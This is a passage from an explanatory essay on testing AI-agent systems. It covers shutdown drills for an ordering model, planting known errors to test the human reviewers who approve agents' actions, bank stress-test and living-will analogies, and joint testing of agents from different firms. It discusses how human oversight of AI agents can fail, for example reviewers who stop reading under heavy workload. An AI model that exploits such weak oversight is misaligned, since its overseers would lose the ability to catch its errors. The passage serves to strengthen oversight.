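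Suppose one of twenty medicine wholesalers switches off its ordering model for two days as a drill. The wholesaler should record when the last automated order went out, how many orders staff placed by hand, and how much extra the other nineteen wholesalers sold. If staff manage 60% of the usual orders, ten days of stock falls to 9.2 and no pharmacy runs short. But at that rate the stock would run out after 25 days if the model stayed off, and counting only shortages would miss this.

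Repeating the drill is more useful than doing it once. At the hospital group that let an agent order its blood, a yearly drill would probably have shown, while the old staff were still there, that stopping the agent was becoming more disruptive. Repetition also lets people compare a system with its own past instead of guessing what is normal for other systems.

Drills can make a system look better than it is, though, because managers who know the date can bring in extra staff and stock up. Unannounced drills are more accurate, but they are hard to justify where a mistake could hurt patients. It seems sensible to begin with announced drills on functions that people can restart within minutes, and to run unannounced ones only after those go well.

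People who approve agents' actions need testing as well. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 19 of 20 planted errors with three minutes for each decision, but only 8 of 20 with the 36 seconds their normal workload allows. The organisation then knows, before a real error gets through, that its safeguard fails under that workload. Reid and colleagues would also track how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at each one and how often they overrule the agent. On its own, a low rate of overruling could mean either that the agents are good or that the reviewers have stopped reading.

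### Stress tests and wind-down plans

Bank supervisors usually test for disaster on paper, by calculating whether each bank would have enough capital to survive a hypothetical severe recession. When American regulators ran these stress tests in 2009, they found that 10 of the 19 largest banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital, and publishing the results helped restore confidence.

A stress test shows only whether a system can survive the disaster its designers chose to simulate. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test had measured its capital, but Dexia failed because it could no longer borrow enough to fund itself. A test of an AI-run supply chain could fail in the same way if it assumed a two-day stop and the real one lasted two months.

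Testing banks one at a time also misses how they react to each other. The Bank of England tried to capture these reactions in an exercise completed in 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. Each firm said what it would do in a market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect and asked the firms again. Some funds were counting on loans that the banks said they would not make. Neither group could have discovered this by testing itself. A similar exercise for AI might reveal that ten firms plan to switch to the same backup model.

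Large banks must also write wind-down plans, often called living wills, explaining how they could close without causing wider damage. In 2016 American regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks as not credible. Even when a plan exists, authorities may not use it. Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse, but when the bank failed in March 2023 they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead, partly because they feared that carrying out the plan would set off a wider crisis. Barrett and colleagues describe this kind of unwillingness. Because of it, the harm that using a plan might cause matters as much as whether a plan exists.

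### Testing a whole population of agents

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues advise an organisation that runs all its own agents to test them together in stages, starting with simulations and gradually moving to settings where a failure could do more harm. They recommend comparing several kinds of evidence, because no single test is reliable enough.

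Their 2026 study covers the harder case, in which the agents belong to different firms. No firm can test the whole system, because it can't see inside the others' agents or run copies of them. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They propose requiring firms that share a marketplace to test their agents together in a realistic environment. A firm that can't arrange this can test its agents against imitations of the others, but the result will depend on how well it guesses their behaviour.

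A version of this already exists for share trading. US exchanges regularly rehearse the market-wide circuit breaker, and some member firms have to take part. The rehearsals show whether everyone's systems receive and obey the halt signal, but not what traders would do with real money at stake, such as selling early to beat the halt.

Test results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests when only a few others are competing for places. Six months later it may face dozens, from many suppliers and with different strategies. An offset rate measured in the first market would be a poor guide to the second, so testing would have to continue for as long as the agents were in use.

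On the open internet, nobody has the authority to make every owner take part in a drill. Reid and colleagues say that no single operator could halt a failure spreading across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if a halt caused disruption. Anyone organising a drill across platforms would face the same legal question, and would probably want an answer before switching anything off.
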